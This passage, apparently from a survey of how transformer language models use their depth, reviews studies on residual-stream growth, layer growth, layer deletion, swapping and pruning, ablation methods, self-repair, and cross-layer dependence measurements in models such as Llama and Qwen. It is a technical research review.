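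By the researchers' measures, the scaling didn't improve the use of depth. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues, which uses future-token effects to estimate how deep in the model the computation takes place, was lower with the scaling than without it. The researchers also read off a prediction at every depth using a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction at each layer. The scaled model reached its final prediction at an earlier layer than the standard model, leaving less for the late layers to change.

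These results don't strictly contradict the deletion results of Sun, Song and colleagues, since a late layer can have a larger total effect on the current prediction without doing more for later tokens. The disagreement about loss is harder to explain. Longer training may not explain it, because Srivastava and Kanan still found a benefit after training 1.3-billion-parameter models on up to 107 billion tokens, with the learning rate chosen separately for each design. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 21.0 for pre-norm and 16.7 with the scaling. The studies used different training text and settings, and none isolates the reason their results differ.

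### Growing a model from the middle

Kapl and colleagues mainly studied changes to the training schedule rather than the architecture. Their grown models start with a few layers. After a period of training, they copy four layers from the middle of the stack, insert the copies there and continue training. The copies start out identical to the originals and then diverge. They repeat this until the model reaches full depth, which is 24 layers for the 1.7B model.

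They compared two versions of the method. MIDAS, from earlier work, divides the stack into blocks of four layers and copies the middle block. LIDAS, their own variant, copies the four layers around the exact middle, even if they span two blocks. The table gives the loss on held-out text and the percentage scores on maths word problems and on "reasoning primitives", which are small synthetic tasks such as tracking the values of variables.

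| Size | Training | Loss | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | Standard | 2.18 | 3.7 | 30.1 |
| 360M | LayerNorm scaling | 2.16 | 2.9 | 31.4 |
| 360M | MIDAS | 2.18 | 4.4 | 28.2 |
| 360M | LIDAS | 2.16 | 4.4 | 31.2 |
| 1.7B | Standard | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| 1.7B | LayerNorm scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 |
| 1.7B | MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| 1.7B | LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

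The reasoning gains are clearer at 1.7B than at 360M, where most of the differences are small. The gains in the 360M model grow after extra training on mathematical text, with LIDAS scoring 50.4 on the primitives and the standard model 33.1. LayerNorm scaling also does well on the primitives at 1.7B, ahead of MIDAS, but it is the worst of the four on word problems. Growing a model also made training 29% faster, because the early stages have fewer layers to run.

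The grown models rely more on their late layers. On a variable-tracking task, the standard 1.7B model nearly reaches its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models' accuracy keeps rising until the last layer. The grown models also have higher depth scores, especially on maths problems. All these models have the same pre-norm design, so that design alone can't determine how little the late layers do.

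At 1.7B, the grown models have almost the same loss as the standard one, so their late layers might be doing some of the same computation at a greater depth rather than adding to the total. Their better reasoning scores suggest that the extra steps are sometimes useful, but growth also changes how the layers are initialized, which could explain the improvement instead.

Growth also affects how the model organises its circuits. In the middle of the MIDAS model, each block of four layers repeats a similar cycle. Skipping the second layer of a block most disrupts computation at later tokens, often in the next layer. The third layer depends directly on the outputs of almost all earlier layers. Kapl and colleagues suggest that the second layer prepares features and the third combines them. Swapping whole blocks does relatively little damage, but reversing the order of four layers does much more,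 especially when they span two blocks. A layer's contribution in this model therefore depends on its position within a block as well as its depth.

### Models that differ in depth

If growth of the residual stream makes late layers ineffective, adding layers should bring diminishing returns. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), Muhtar, Song and colleagues trained pre-norm models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. They chose the best learning rate for each depth and kept the other settings the same. The models ranged from 900 million to 2.3 billion parameters.

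They gave each model three scores:

- The usefulness score is the share of layers that the model needs for more than a linear computation. The researchers replace a layer with the linear map that best fits its inputs and outputs, and count the layer as useful if the loss rises by more than 10%.
- The causal score takes Csordás and colleagues' measure of how much later layers use a skipped layer, averages it over all pairs of layers and divides by the square root of the number of layers.
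- The permutation score is the average change in loss, as a fraction of the original loss, when two layers trade places. A low score means that the layers are largely interchangeable.

All three scores fell as depth increased, with usefulness dropping from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32. The paper's counts of effective layers don't quite match these scores, because they include all 12 layers in the shallowest model and 18 of 32 in the deepest. By either measure, the number of useful layers rises with depth while their share falls. The deepest model also predicted text best, with a perplexity of 13.47 against 13.72 for the 12-layer model, so the extra 20 layers helped somewhat.

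Part of the decline in these scores may come from how the researchers define them. They divide the causal score by the square root of the number of layers, so it would be 39% lower for a 32-layer model than for a 12-layer one even if the layers influenced one another just as much on average. The usefulness threshold is also high, since a 10% rise in loss would take the 12-layer model's perplexity from 13.7 to about 17.8. If a deeper model divides the same computation among more layers, fewer of them will reach that threshold on their own. A layer that performs an essential but linear step also counts as useless.

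The scores also combine all of a model's layers into one number, so they don't show whether the ineffective layers are early or late. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers another explanation for diminishing returns, in which similar layers mainly average out one another's errors.

Muhtar and colleagues then tried to limit the growth of the stream with several kinds of sparsity, a term they use broadly for anything that reduces how many parts of the model interact. These included stronger weight decay, longer training texts, attention heads that share some of their computation, and mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. More sparsity generally went with lower variance and better layer scores. A 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters that combined several of these methods scored 4.6 points higher on downstream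 tasks than a naively trained one.

Their theory supports only part of this account. In its simplified stream, each layer adds a random linear function of a masked copy of the stream. If $\rho$ is the fraction that the mask lets through and $\alpha$ measures the strength of the weights, the variance grows by at most a factor of $(1+\sqrt{\alpha\rho})^2$ per layer. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound after 32 layers is about 446 for an unmasked stream and 23 when $\rho$ is a quarter. Sparsity thus limits growth, but the model has no Norm, so its layers don't approach the identity as the stream grows, and a sparser mask brings each layer closer to the identity. The evidence that sparsity makes deep layers more effective therefore comes from the experiments, where each method may also help for reasons unrelated to variance.

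### Training with up to 512 layers

Srivastava and Kanan tested a much wider range of depths, training models of the same narrow width with 48, 96, 192, 256, 384 and 512 layers. The standard pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers, then stopped improving and got worse at 512. Training failed for post-norm models with 192 or more layers. Models with LayerNorm scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, as did models with peri-norm, which normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer.

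This counts against the idea that LayerNorm scaling will help most in very deep models. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small language models, uses the scaling and suggests that it may have more impact at greater depth.

DeepNet and LayerRoPE did better. DeepNet enlarges the stream before adding each write and then normalises the result. It improved at every depth but had a higher loss than LayerRoPE, Srivastava and Kanan's own design, which improved almost steadily up to 512 layers. LayerRoPE scales down what each layer reads and scales up what it writes. LayerNorm scaling resembles a fixed version of the scaling down. The scaling up may matter more, because amplifying a layer's output also amplifies its response to its input, which can offset the $1/\sigma$ in the Jacobian.

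All the models in the main sweep used the same learning rate, and each 512-layer result comes from a single run. When the researchers tuned the rate for each design, LayerRoPE still had the lowest loss at every depth. They list post-norm, peri-norm and LayerNorm scaling among the designs that still broke down, but not standard pre-norm, so the shared rate may explain some of the pre-norm model's problems.

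The models were also tiny, with 18 to 111 million parameters. Each added layer had only about 0.2 million, compared with about 30 million in a layer of GPT-2 XL. A narrow residual stream has fewer separate directions for layers to write in, so early and late writes may interfere with each other more than in a wide model. GPT-3 has only 96 layers, and the pre-norm models in the sweep were still improving at that depth. Depth could therefore stop helping at a very different point in large models. The other training experiments used larger models, but even the 7B run with LayerNorm scaling used only 20 billion tokens, far fewer than companies use to train a model of that size.

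### Other ways to combine what layers write

Some designs try to control the size of the residual stream. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces the usual normalisation with a function whose output can't exceed a fixed size, and proves that under suitable settings this gives a smaller output variance than LayerNorm scaling.

Another approach is to scale down the writes. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) found that suitable scaling by depth keeps the norm stable even in very deep networks. Consider a stream of norm 1 that receives 64 unrelated writes, also of norm 1. The first write is as long as the stream, and the last is 12.5% as long. Dividing every write by $\sqrt{64}$ makes the first 12.5% as long as the stream and the last about 9%. The layers' relative contributions are now similar, but only because the early ones have shrunk, and the last layer's has also fallen slightly.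 Equal contributions across depth are therefore not evidence that late layers do more.

Some designs go further and replace the single running sum. Srivastava and Kanan describe Attention Residuals as combining the outputs of earlier layers with learned weights instead of adding them equally, which keeps the result from growing with depth. Hyper-Connections carries several parallel streams and learns how to mix them. Such designs could let a late layer receive an early layer's output at a useful size without every layer in between having to write longer vectors.

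## Experiments that delete or reorder whole layers

Researchers can test a layer's importance without further training by deleting it from a trained model. They skip the layer at every token and measure how much worse the predictions become. This gives the layer's total effect, including future-token effects, because later tokens can no longer use what the layer would have written at earlier ones.

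### Single layers

Most work on ablation, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, concerns individual components, but researchers have also deleted whole layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an early test on transformers in which only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. Researchers had already found the same pattern in ResNets, image networks that also add each layer's output to a running sum.

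Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, compared deleting a layer to swapping it with the next one, so that both layers still ran but in the wrong order. They tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models (a family from EleutherAI), with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on a million tokens of varied text. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

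The first layer was the exception in every model. Deleting or swapping it made the model spread its probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer is an extension of the embedding that converts raw token vectors into the form later layers use, so without it those layers have almost no usable information about the current token. They describe the layer as a function of the current token only. That can't be strictly true, because its attention heads read earlier tokens, but the explanation only requires that most of the layer's output comes from the current token.

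The effect of moving the last layer varies more between models. GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions when their last two layers were swapped, while some Pythia models failed about as badly as they did without their first layer. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because the two families differ in several ways. For instance, Pythia runs the attention and MLP sublayers of a layer in parallel.

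Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, found that the last layer of Llama-2 7B matters mostly because of its MLP. Deleting the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, while deleting only the MLP raised it to 12.35 and deleting only the attention raised it to 7.65. They suggest that this MLP works as part of the unembedding. Since no layer follows it, the MLP matters almost entirely through its direct effect on the current prediction.

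### What swapping two layers tests

A little algebra shows why a swap is gentler than a deletion. Let $x$ be the stream that enters two adjacent layers, and let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ be what each would write. In the normal order the stream leaves as $x + f(x) + g(x+f(x))$, and after a swap as $x + g(x) + f(x+g(x))$. The difference is

$$\big[g(x+f(x)) - g(x)\big] - \big[f(x+g(x)) - f(x)\big]$$

The left bracket is how much what the second layer writes depends on what the first layer writes. The right bracket is how much what the first layer writes changes when that layer comes after the second. If both are small, swapping the layers does no harm, even if both write something essential. Deleting the first layer removes both $f(x)$ and the left bracket.

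Swapping adjacent layers therefore mainly tests whether a layer uses the output of the one just before it. Robustness to swapping is evidence that circuits with consecutive steps in adjacent layers are uncommon, but it provides little evidence about longer-range circuits. For example, if an induction head in layer 12 reads the output of a previous-token head in layer 5, swapping layers 5 and 6 doesn't change the order of the two heads.

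It also doesn't follow that neighbouring layers do the same job. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) tests this separately by overwriting one layer's weights with a copy of another's. If two layers are duplicates, replacing either with the other should change the model's output very little. Garcia measures the change as the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, replacements among layers 4 to 8 gave divergences of around 0.04, while every pair involving the first or last layer gave more than 2.0.

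Newer models differ on this test. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of the 31 adjacent pairs had a replacement divergence below 0.05. In Qwen3-8B, no pair fell below 0.10, although swapping layers changed the predictions much less than replacing them did. The middle layers of Qwen3-8B seem to make separate contributions that don't depend much on their order, so calling them redundant would be misleading. The replacement test is harsh, though, because it doubles one layer's computation as well as removing the other's.

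### How researchers chose layers to prune

Much of the evidence on deletion comes from pruning, which aims to make models smaller and cheaper to run. Men and colleagues proposed ranking layers by block influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the stream entering a layer and the stream leaving it:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

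Block influence is averaged over texts and token positions. It depends only on how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream vector, so a layer that lengthens the vector without rotating it scores zero.

When Men and colleagues deleted the 9 lowest-scoring of Llama-2 7B's 32 layers, the average score on 13 benchmarks fell from 47.8 to 41.2. Deleting a single layer from this model or from Baichuan2-7B, a mainly Chinese-language model, did the least harm in the middle and later layers. They attribute this to the growth of the residual stream in pre-norm models, the mechanism that Sun, Song and colleagues later called the curse of depth.

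Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted a contiguous block instead. For a block of $n$ layers starting at layer $l$, they measured the angular distance between its input and its output at the last token of each text:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

The distance $d$ is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for orthogonal ones. For a fixed $n$, they computed $d$ for every possible starting layer, deleted the block with the smallest $d$, and connected the layers on either side.

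The whole block has to be measured because scores for single layers don't show whether the layers' changes add up or partly cancel. If each layer writes a vector with 20% of the stream's norm, orthogonal to everything already there, one layer turns the stream by 11°, a distance of 0.06, and ten turn it by 35°, a distance of 0.19. If the layers partly undid one another's changes, the total could be much smaller.

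After deleting the block, the researchers usually "healed" the model by adding small matrices to its weights and training them briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. As they deleted more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came when they had deleted 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the first-generation Qwen models.

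The smallest distances were mostly in deep blocks, but blocks that included the last layer had the largest or nearly the largest distances. Gromov and colleagues conclude that one should never delete the final layer. This fits Men and colleagues' result for the last MLP, since a layer that prepares the residual stream for the unembedding would have to change it a lot.

They also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, without measuring anything. After healing, Llama-2 70B performed about as well as when they had chosen the block by distance. Before healing, its question-answering accuracy fell quickly towards chance, and its loss rose even after small deletions. The deepest layers thus have sizeable total effects in the model as trained, and the more striking results depend on retraining the remaining layers.

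Gromov and colleagues think healing repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut and doesn't add knowledge. They may be right, since healing involves so little training. But the remaining layers can also learn to do some of what the removed layers did, so a healed model's score shows whether a model can work without those layers, not how much the original model used them.

### Which tasks suffer

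Multiple-choice accuracy can hold steady even when deleting layers makes a model much worse at predicting text. When Men and colleagues deleted 9 layers from a compressed version of Llama-2 7B, its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8, but its MMLU score barely changed, from 43.2 to 43.4. A model only needs to rank the right option above three others, and it can still do that when its probabilities are much less accurate.

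Accuracy on other tasks drops much sooner. Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning in Llama-2 70B lowered accuracy on GSM8K maths problems and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. They suggest that early layers store and retrieve knowledge while deep layers matter for reasoning.

Men and colleagues explain a similar contrast differently, proposing that errors accumulate when the model generates text. Deleting 9 layers from Llama-2 7B cut its score on XSum, a summarisation test, from 19.4 to 0.7. The 13-billion-parameter version lost a similar share of its layers, but its score fell only from 23.5 to 17.6, perhaps because larger models are more robust.

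Two results suggest that accumulated errors aren't the whole explanation. HellaSwag doesn't require the model to generate anything, yet accuracy on it still drops as soon as layers are removed. Gromov and colleagues also had the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning. The second result is weaker evidence because the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when answering directly, so it had less accuracy to lose.

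The evidence for the reasoning hypothesis is also limited. HellaSwag scores may depend on small differences in how probable a text is, in which case their early decline would reflect general damage to prediction rather than a specific loss of reasoning. GSM8K is better evidence, but one maths benchmark can't establish that early and late layers do different jobs. The survival of MMLU performance shows only that the healed model could answer without the deleted layers, not that the knowledge is in the early ones.

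### Results for newer models

The finding that a quarter or half of a model's layers can be removed with little damage holds mainly for models from 2023. In *FINERCUT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the methods of Men and Gromov, without healing, to Meta's Llama 3 models. Removing 25% of the layers from Llama 3 8B lowered its MMLU score from 66.2 to 35.7 and raised its perplexity from 11.3 to around 1,000. Llama-2 7B had lost only 1.4 points on MMLU after a slightly larger deletion.

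Llama 3 70B still kept its MMLU score, although its perplexity nearly doubled. Gromov and colleagues had speculated that small models might be harder to prune because they are trained more relative to their size, which leaves fewer unneeded parameters. The Llama 3 results are consistent with this explanation.

Part of the damage came from the choice of layers. Zhang and colleagues' own method treats attention and MLP sublayers separately. At each step, they test the deletion of each remaining sublayer individually, then remove the one whose deletion changes the model's output least. With 25% of its sublayers removed, Llama 3 8B scored 62.8 on MMLU. The 70B model kept 99% of its original performance after they removed 34 of its 80 attention sublayers.

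Most of the removable attention layers were late in the model. The search is biased towards this result, because for deletions of up to 40% it considers only the last 60% of layers. Within those layers it can delete either attention or MLPs, so the finding that attention is easier to remove than MLPs is more reliable than the finding that late layers are easier to remove than early ones.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect attention in deep layers to be dispensable. Some heads direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries almost no information about the text. These heads are concentrated in deeper layers, and removing them hardly changes accuracy. Removing other heads has more variable effects and sometimes lowers accuracy.

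Garcia's measurements are the most direct comparison of depths in newer models. Garcia tested both models below on the same 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, without healing (further training to recover lost performance). Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is 35 in Qwen3-8B and 31 in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Layers deleted | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1, 2, 3 | 112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15, 17, 20 | 10% |
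| Qwen3-8B | 28, 31, 32 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2, 3, 5 | 490% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9, 10, 11 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24, 25, 26 | 40% |

In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, deleting layers near the start causes the largest loss. Llama loses about as much from deleting three layers a third of the way through the model as from deleting three layers four-fifths of the way through, and it loses 85% when five layers are deleted at either depth. In Qwen, deleting late layers causes a considerably larger loss than deleting middle ones. Neither result supports a steady decline in importance with depth.

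The table is not a fair sample of each depth, because pruning methods picked the sets of layers, in some cases specifically to find deletions that do little damage. But deleting a control set spread over Qwen3-8B (layers 10, 20 and 25) reduced performance by 17%, so deleting the middle of that model seems less harmful than deleting its late layers.

Ranking layers by block influence selected layers 2, 3 and 5 for deletion in Llama 3.1 8B. These layers rotate the residual stream very little, yet deleting them multiplies perplexity almost sixfold. One would expect such a large effect if later layers are sensitive to the directions in which early layers write. Implementations of the score may vary, though. When Zhang and colleagues used it on Llama 3 8B, the results were identical to those of the block method, so it presumably selected the same contiguous layers.

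Importance can also be concentrated in one unexpected layer. Deleting layer 6 of Qwen3-8B raises perplexity by 74%, compared with 23% for layer 1, 11% for layer 32 and 2.5% for layer 17. Layer 6 may create the model's massive activations. Shi and colleagues traced such activations to a single layer in each model they studied, but Garcia does not test whether layer 6 creates them in Qwen3-8B.

### What a small or large loss can mean

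A small loss in performance when a layer is deleted may mean that the layer does little, that other layers duplicate its work, or that later layers make up for its absence. Deleting several layers together can help detect duplication. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that deleting layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raises perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% or 5.4%, respectively. If these effects were independent, they would compound to 18%, but deleting all three layers raises perplexity by 22%, so each layer matters more when the others are missing.

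This excess is modest, and duplication isn't the only possible cause. Each deletion also moves the residual stream further from the inputs later layers received in training, and the harm may grow faster than the distance.

Unfamiliar inputs can also account for much of a large drop in performance. Deleting layers 1 and 2 of Qwen3-8B raises its perplexity by 423%, but deleting layers 1, 2 and 3 raises it by only 112%. The absence of layers 1 and 2 can't explain most of the 423% increase, because they are missing in both cases. Layer 3 apparently produces harmful output when it doesn't receive its usual input.

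The same doubt applies to a catastrophic result at the first layer. That the trained model can't run without what this layer writes doesn't mean that most of the model's useful computation happens there. Lad and colleagues' explanation, that the layer converts the embedding to a usable form, requires no elaborate circuit.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

All of these experiments use zero ablation, which removes a layer's writes completely. Lad and colleagues considered replacing each write with its average but chose deletion for consistency with their swaps. The choice matters because a write can have a constant part that the model needs but that carries no information about the text, and deletion removes this part while averaging keeps it.

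Suppose a layer adds $b + v$ to the residual stream, where $b$ is the same for every text and $v$ varies around zero with mean squared norm $s^2$. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the layer's output with $b$. Resampling ablation replaces it with the layer's output on another text, $b + v'$, where $v'$ is independent of $v$. The mean squared change to the stream is as follows.

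| Ablation | Mean squared change | With $\|b\| = 10$ and $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\|b\|^2 + s^2$ | 109 |
| Mean | $s^2$ | 9 |
| Resampling | $2s^2$ | 18 |

In this example, zero ablation disturbs the residual stream far more than the other ablations do, and nearly all of the disturbance comes from removing a constant. The massive activations of Llama-2 7B behave like such a constant. Zero ablation can therefore rank a layer first when it mostly supplies a constant, though such a layer shouldn't rank highly if the aim is to find where the model computes its answer.

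Mean ablation has drawbacks too. If a layer writes $+1$ and $-1$ equally often along some direction, and never anything else, the average is 0, a value the later layers never normally receive. One also has to average separately at each position, because a single position can dominate the overall average. In a text of 100 tokens, if the first token's write has norm 10,000 and the rest are small, the overall average has a norm of about 100, which would swamp an ordinary token's stream of norm 10.

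Resampling replaces a layer's write with one that the same layer produced on a different text, so the new write carries information about the wrong text. In the test of how GPT-2 handles years, a write from a sentence about 1701 removes the original year and can also cause later layers to use 1701 instead. The resulting loss therefore combines the effects of removing correct information and adding false information, and it depends on which texts the researcher chooses as sources for the replacement writes.

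### Self-repair and the number of layers left

Compensation by later layers has a simple expression in terms of direct effects. Let $D_k$ be layer $k$'s direct effect on the correct token's logit in the intact model, and $D'_k$ its direct effect after the deletion of layer $l$. If the final normalisation stays fixed, the total loss from deleting layer $l$ is

$$T_l = D_l + \sum_{k>l} \big(D_k - D'_k\big)$$

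A later layer that relied on the deleted one adds less to the correct logit than before, so its term is positive and the loss grows. A layer that compensates adds more, or subtracts less, so its term is negative. Self-repair occurs when the negative terms offset part of $D_l$.

McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention sublayer, another could compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the most likely token.

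An MLP of this kind can produce self-repair without any spare component. Suppose an attention head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.4 in response. Deleting the head also stops the MLP from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair across several model families and traced part of it to small sets of neurons that behave this way, which they call anti-erasure.

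The other mechanism they identify is the rescaling by the final normalisation. If deleting a head makes the final stream 3% shorter, and the other components had contributed 10 to a logit, their contribution rises to about 10.3 without any later component changing its output. On some prompts self-repair overshot, leaving the logit higher than before the deletion, so multiplying deletion results by a fixed factor can't correct them.

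When a late layer is deleted, few layers remain after it to compensate, and after the last layer only the rescaling can. The loss from deleting a late layer should therefore be close to the layer's direct effect, which agrees with what McGrath and colleagues measured. A small loss from deleting an early or middle layer is weaker evidence that the layer does little, because later layers may have compensated.

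Later layers may depend on an early layer instead of compensating for its loss, so having more of them doesn't make the early layer safer to delete overall. At the first layer, dependence clearly outweighs compensation. Deleting a middle layer shows only the net effect, so a layer that some later layers rely on and others compensate for can appear to do almost nothing.

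## Experiments that trace which later layers use an earlier one

Skipping a layer and scoring the output gives a single number, which combines the layer's direct effect with the responses of all later layers. Csordás and colleagues measured those responses separately by skipping one layer at a time, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, and recording how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed. These experiments come closer to finding circuits than any others on whole layers, because they identify pairs of layers that work together.

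### Measuring how much one layer depends on another

The measurement takes two runs on the same text. In the first, the model runs normally and the researchers record the residual stream $h_l$ that enters each layer $l$. In the second, the model skips layer $s$, so that $\bar h_{s+1} = \bar h_s$, where the bar marks values from this run. All the later layers still run, but on a changed stream. A layer's write is the stream that leaves it minus the stream that enters it, so the relative change in layer $l$'s write is

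$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

A score of 0 means that layer $l$ writes the same vector whether or not layer $s$ runs. The score is 1 if layer $l$ writes nothing and 2 if it writes the negative of its usual vector, though the published plots stop at 1. In the earlier example with three writes, skipping A would give M a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

Because a later layer's write can change without much effect on the output, the researchers also measured the change in the output as $\|y-\bar y\|$, where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the lists of output probabilities in the two runs. If skipping a layer moves a probability of 0.8 from one token to another, this distance is 1.13. The maximum is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The distance mostly reflects changes in likely tokens. A token whose probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 adds almost nothing to it, even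 though the token becomes a hundred times less likely.

Most of the results come from ten GSM8K problems. For each pair of layers, the researchers kept the highest score across all tokens and problems. They chose the maximum because the model might need some late layers only rarely, when a problem requires deep computation, and an average could hide those cases.

To isolate future-token effects, they skipped layer $s$ only up to a randomly chosen position in the text and measured changes only after it. In the Harry Potter example, the test would detect the previous-token head only if the chosen position fell between the first "Potter" and the second "Harry". A later position would leave the second "Harry" out of the measurement.

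### Results for Llama 3.1 70B

The first and second halves of the model differ on every measure except the effect on output probabilities over all tokens, which includes the current prediction.

| What the researchers measured | Skipping a first-half layer | Skipping a second-half layer |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers' writes, all tokens | Large change | Small change |
| Output probabilities, all tokens | Large change | About as large |
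| Later layers' writes, later tokens only | Large change | Almost none, except for a few layers at the very top |
| Output probabilities, later tokens only | Large change | Much smaller change |

Layers in the second half of the model thus appear to work mostly independently of one another. Each one reads what the first half has written, and its output affects the current prediction, but later layers would write nearly the same vectors without it. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half integrates information and builds on intermediate results, while the second half refines the probabilities for the next token.

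The effects on later writes are small partly because the earlier writes are themselves small compared with the stream. The relative contributions of Llama's layers drop near the middle, and a write that makes up 5% of the stream can change the next layer's input by only about 5%. The next layer's own write will change little unless that layer is especially sensitive to the direction of the change.

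A layer's output can reach later tokens only through the attention sublayers of subsequent layers. Layer 75 has only five of these after it, in layers 76 to 80, but layer 45 has 35, so a shortage of later layers can't explain why the future-token effect falls so early.

Disturbances from early layers also pass through more layers, so they can grow more. If a disturbance grew by 3% at each layer, relative to the writes it affects, it would be about 3.3 times as large after 40 layers. An early layer could then have high scores for much later layers even if its effect on the next few layers were no larger than a late layer's. Removing a write from the input of one later layer at a time avoids this problem.

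### Why late layers still matter

The detailed results show that skipping second-half layers has a much smaller effect on predictions at later tokens, but not on the prediction at the current token. Some summaries come close to saying that late layers are unimportant. The paper's abstract says that skipping second-half layers has a much smaller effect on "future computations and output predictions", without separating current from later tokens. Kapl and colleagues describe the same work as showing that these layers contribute much less to the final output distribution, which conflicts with the roughly equal effects on probabilities over all tokens.

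The future-token test keeps the text fixed. When a model generates text, a late layer can also affect later tokens by changing which token the model chooses, and the test doesn't measure this effect. Suppose skipping a late layer changes the chosen token at 2% of steps. The chance that a 100-token answer stays the same is then $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, even if the layer's writes have no effect on later tokens through attention.

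*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that which layers matter depends on how the model is tested. When the tests scored the likelihood of given answers, models could lose most layers with little harm, and only the first few were critical. When the models had to generate their answers, middle and deep layers became indispensable for reasoning and for keeping long texts coherent. Errors in the tokens a model chooses could cause this difference, but generation may also be a harder test.

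Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful for a model to spend half its layers refining probabilities, because most practical tasks depend only on the few likeliest tokens. Their output measure somewhat weakens this argument, because it mainly reflects changes in likely tokens, so late layers must sometimes change the probabilities of those tokens too. How often they do so is unclear, since the published value is a maximum.

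### Removing a write from one layer's input

Skipping a layer affects both the later layers that read its output directly and those that depend on it only through other layers. Suppose layer 20 reads what layer 5 writes, and layer 40 reads only what layer 20 writes. Skipping layer 5 changes the output of both later layers, so both appear to use layer 5 directly.

The local version of the experiment separates the two. It takes the stream that enters layer $l$ in the normal run and subtracts only what layer $s$ wrote:

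$$\bar h_l = h_l-(h_{s+1}-h_s)$$

Layer $l$ then runs on this altered input, and the researchers compare its new write with its original one. They discard the new write, so the layers after $l$ never receive it. In the example, layer 20's write would change and layer 40's would not.

The paper's second version gives the subtraction as $h_l-h_s$, which would remove the embedding and everything written before layer $s$, but not layer $s$'s own output. In the text, the researchers describe removing the layer's contribution, so they presumably used the formula above.

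On a map of all pairs of layers, a bright spot marks a later layer that responds strongly when one earlier layer's write is removed. The researchers also made a map for later tokens only, which has few bright spots. Because the residual stream at those tokens is intact, a bright spot means that attention in layer $l$ uses something layer $s$ wrote at an earlier token. An induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in this way, so the map can suggest where to look for induction circuits and similar mechanisms.

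A bright spot for a pair of layers isn't enough to identify the circuit. In GPT-2 XL, which has 25 heads per layer, 625 pairs of heads might be responsible, and the MLP of either layer may also be involved. The bright spot also doesn't show what information passes between the layers. To find out, one would have to ablate individual heads and examine what they attend to.

The local test can also miss dependence. If layer 20 has copied layer 5's information into another direction of the stream, layer 40 can read the copy after layer 5's write is removed. A dark spot therefore means that layer $l$ doesn't depend on that particular write when everything else is left unchanged, though it may still depend on the information.

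The layers in a bright pair are not always close together, which fits the finding that swapping neighbouring layers does little harm.

*Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* provides more evidence that neighbouring layers depend little on each other. It tests running pairs of consecutive layers in parallel, so that both receive the same input. Both layers still contribute, and the only change is that the second can't use the first's output. Without retraining, this lowered Llama-2 7B's average benchmark accuracy by only 1.5% and increased the amount of text the model could process per second by 19%.

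Qwen3-32B differs from Llama. When Csordás and colleagues measured effects on later tokens, its early layers seemed to make little use of one another's output. Information began to move between tokens on a large scale only around layer 40 of 64, and from that point nearly all the earlier layers mattered. The local map shows a single layer that collects most of this information, using the output of many previous layers. The late layers after it have weak effects on later predictions, as in Llama. But the layer that later tokens depend on most is well past the middle, so we can't assume that computation for later tokens always ends halfway through a model.

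### Erasing what a token's stream contains

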